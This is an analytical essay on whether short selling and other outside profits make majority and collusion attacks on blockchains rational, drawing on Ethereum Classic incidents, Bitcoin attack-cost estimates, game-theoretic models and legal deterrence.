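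The rented power cost about $192,000. The attacker also earned 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth about $90,000, which covered almost half of that cost. Even without the rewards, the attacker would have broken even with a 3.4 per cent chance of success. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) reports that a third attack replaced over 7,000 blocks, when renting a majority of the network's mining power would in theory have cost $4,860 an hour.

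The attack was clearly deliberate, since the miner's address had done very little mining beforehand and stopped soon afterwards. But the evidence doesn't show whether the attacker also had a short position, because Bitquery traced coins on the ledger, where a bet on an outside exchange would not appear. The attacker had a reason to want the price to hold up, since it still had the stolen coins to sell. A 20 per cent fall would have cost it about $1.1 million.

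Ford and Böhme count defrauding an exchange as an outside profit, so the case supports their general point that the rewards inside a protocol don't determine whether an attack is profitable. The case is much weaker evidence for attacks financed by short selling.

### How much an attacker could cash out

Bitcoin is too large for anyone to rent a majority of its mining power. Farokhnia and Goharshady argued in 2024 that the hardware for a majority would cost about $6.77 billion, and that an attacker could recover this by betting against bitcoin, since annual trading in such bets was more than a thousand times that amount. In his 2025 blog post *Sabotaging Bitcoin*, David Rosenthal (dshr) doubts that the attack would work in practice.

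Trading volume counts the same money many times as traders open and close positions. An attacker has to keep its position open until the attack succeeds, so open interest, the total value of outstanding contracts, is a better measure. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin options just overtook futures for the first time* puts open interest at about $74 billion for options and $65 billion for futures in mid-January 2026. Rosenthal calculates that an attacker who spends about $7.5 billion and wants to earn twice that from a 20 per cent price fall would need a short position of about $83 billion, or 60 per cent of the combined January total.

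Keeping the position open would also be difficult. Rosenthal considers a short position ten times as large as its collateral, opened on the first day of each month of 2025. The exchange would have closed it after a price rise of about 8 per cent, which occurred before the end of the month in nine of the twelve months. Even a successful attacker might not receive all its winnings, because exchanges reduce the winners' positions when losing traders can't pay.

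An existing mining pool would need far less money. Rosenthal estimates that a pool with 30 per cent of the mining power would probably lose no more than $425 million in income while mining in secret, and almost $2 billion in total if the price stayed down for a year. To recover $2 billion from a 20 per cent fall in the price, it would need a short position of $10 billion, only 7 per cent of the January total. Rosenthal's strongest objection here is the risk of detection, because almost a third of the mining power would disappear from the public chain for 17 days on average.

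Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, try to put an upper limit on the profit. In their model, the largest usable short position is the smallest of three amounts: what exchanges can afford to pay out, what other traders will accept, and what position limits allow. Market makers notice unusually one-sided selling and withdraw, typically after about 80 minutes in simulations. Using market data from January 2026, Wang and colleagues estimate that an attack on Bitcoin would cost $24.1 billion and that the attacker could cash out about $1.02 billion, or 4.2 per cent of the cost.

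This is good evidence against an attack by an outsider who has to buy everything and wants a profit, but weaker evidence against one by a pool that already owns its machines. The limit of $1.02 billion is about half of Rosenthal's $2 billion. A pool about to stop mining might care only about the $425 million, and could then profit within the limit if it avoided detection. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different assumptions. The limit may also be too low, because Wang and colleagues count only visible buy and sell orders, and a patient attacker might find more.

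A Nash equilibrium argument that assumes participants seek profit doesn't cover attackers who don't need one. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) cites an estimate by Campbell Harvey that a one-week majority attack would cost about $6 billion, which a determined government could afford.

### A formal version

Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough sketch and invite others to formalise it. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) formalises a version that needs no short selling. In this version, the attacker recruits validators through a program on another ledger and shares the profits of double-spending with them.

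Suppose ten validators have equal votes and an attack needs six of them. A validator earns 10 if it complies while most others comply, and 12 if it attacks while most others attack. It loses 5 if it attacks while most others comply, and gets nothing if it complies while most others attack. When all ten comply, a validator that switches to attacking goes from 10 to −5. Universal compliance is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that any validator that deviates alone lowers its own payoff.

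With the program, validators sign up and pay a deposit. The program orders the attack only once six have joined, and otherwise returns the deposits. A validator that joins still gets 10 if too few others join and gets 12 if enough do, so joining weakly dominates staying out. A deposit above 17 is enough to stop members from disobeying the program.

Compliance is still a Nash equilibrium under the usual assumption that indifferent participants comply, because a validator gains nothing by joining the attack alone. But everyone joining is now a strict equilibrium with a higher payoff, and a public program makes it easy to coordinate on. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a successful attack pays every validator more than compliance, so their proof doesn't show whether the outside profit would be large enough.

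### Whether rational attackers are Byzantine

A large enough outside payment can make any given attack rational, but a deposit still deters every rational participant whose outside profit is smaller than the deposit. If no attacker can sell more than 100 million short and the price can't fall by more than 20 per cent, a loss of more than 20 million deters every short seller, even one that is certain to succeed, though it wouldn't deter a Byzantine participant. Ford and Böhme therefore go further than their argument supports when they conclude that rational and Byzantine participants are equivalent in open systems and that designers gain nothing by assuming rationality.

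Assuming that attackers can raise enough money doesn't remove this limit, because every bet needs someone to take the other side. Ford and Böhme's attacker profits by surprising people who trusted the system. If traders expect such attacks, they will demand better terms or refuse to bet. Some protocols, such as a backup service shared by co-workers, have no coin to sell short.

The argument does show that an equilibrium proof is incomplete if its payoffs leave out what participants own elsewhere. *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) adds an outside gain and an outside cost to the attacker's expected payoff. Estimating these terms is much harder, because a designer can't see participants' outside positions, which may include benefits like the publicity Qubic got from its Monero campaign. Ford and Böhme also point out that markets for betting against a coin grow as the coin becomes more important,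 so a deposit large enough today may later be too small.

A designer can measure part of the danger without knowing anyone's motives. *PREStO* (2019) describes the griefing factor, which is the loss an attacker causes others divided by its own loss inside the protocol. If the other participants own coins worth 1 billion, a 20 per cent fall in price costs them 200 million. An attacker that loses 10 million to cause this has a griefing factor of 20. A high factor means even a small outside motive could lead to much damage.

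### Legal identity instead of incentives

Ford and Böhme exclude closed systems whose participants are known and bound by contracts, because the threat of a lawsuit may deter an attack that deposits don't. They make a similar exception for a national currency whose users must prove their identity, since the police could find and arrest an attacker.

Suppose an attack is certain to earn 20 million from short selling and there are no deposits. If a court would award damages of 50 million, the attack loses money on average when the attacker has more than a 40 per cent chance of having to pay them. With a deposit of 10 million, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. But if the court can seize only 15 million of the attacker's assets, an attacker with no deposit makes a profit of 5 million even if it always loses the case.

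A ledger with approved participants can also cost less to run than an open one, provided that the block reward is fixed from outside, according to an extension of Budish's model cited in *Pravuil* (2021). In *Trust at Scale* (2024), Budish considers anonymous trust based on incentives severely limited "without implicit support from rule of law".

The exchanges where an attacker would collect its winnings may already help protect an open protocol. Wang and colleagues argue that anonymous markets are too small for a profitable attack, and that the markets large enough for one check their customers' identities. Rosenthal thinks that even loosely regulated exchanges would try to identify anyone placing a bet large enough to profit from an attack, and that their terms of service would let them obstruct it. The protocol's security would then depend partly on companies that its equilibrium analysis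 doesn't include.

Ford and Böhme also suggest a weaker form of rationality, in which people join an open system for the rewards but mostly behave honestly once they have a stake in it. Short selling is then less of a threat, but only because the designer is again assuming that most participants are honest.
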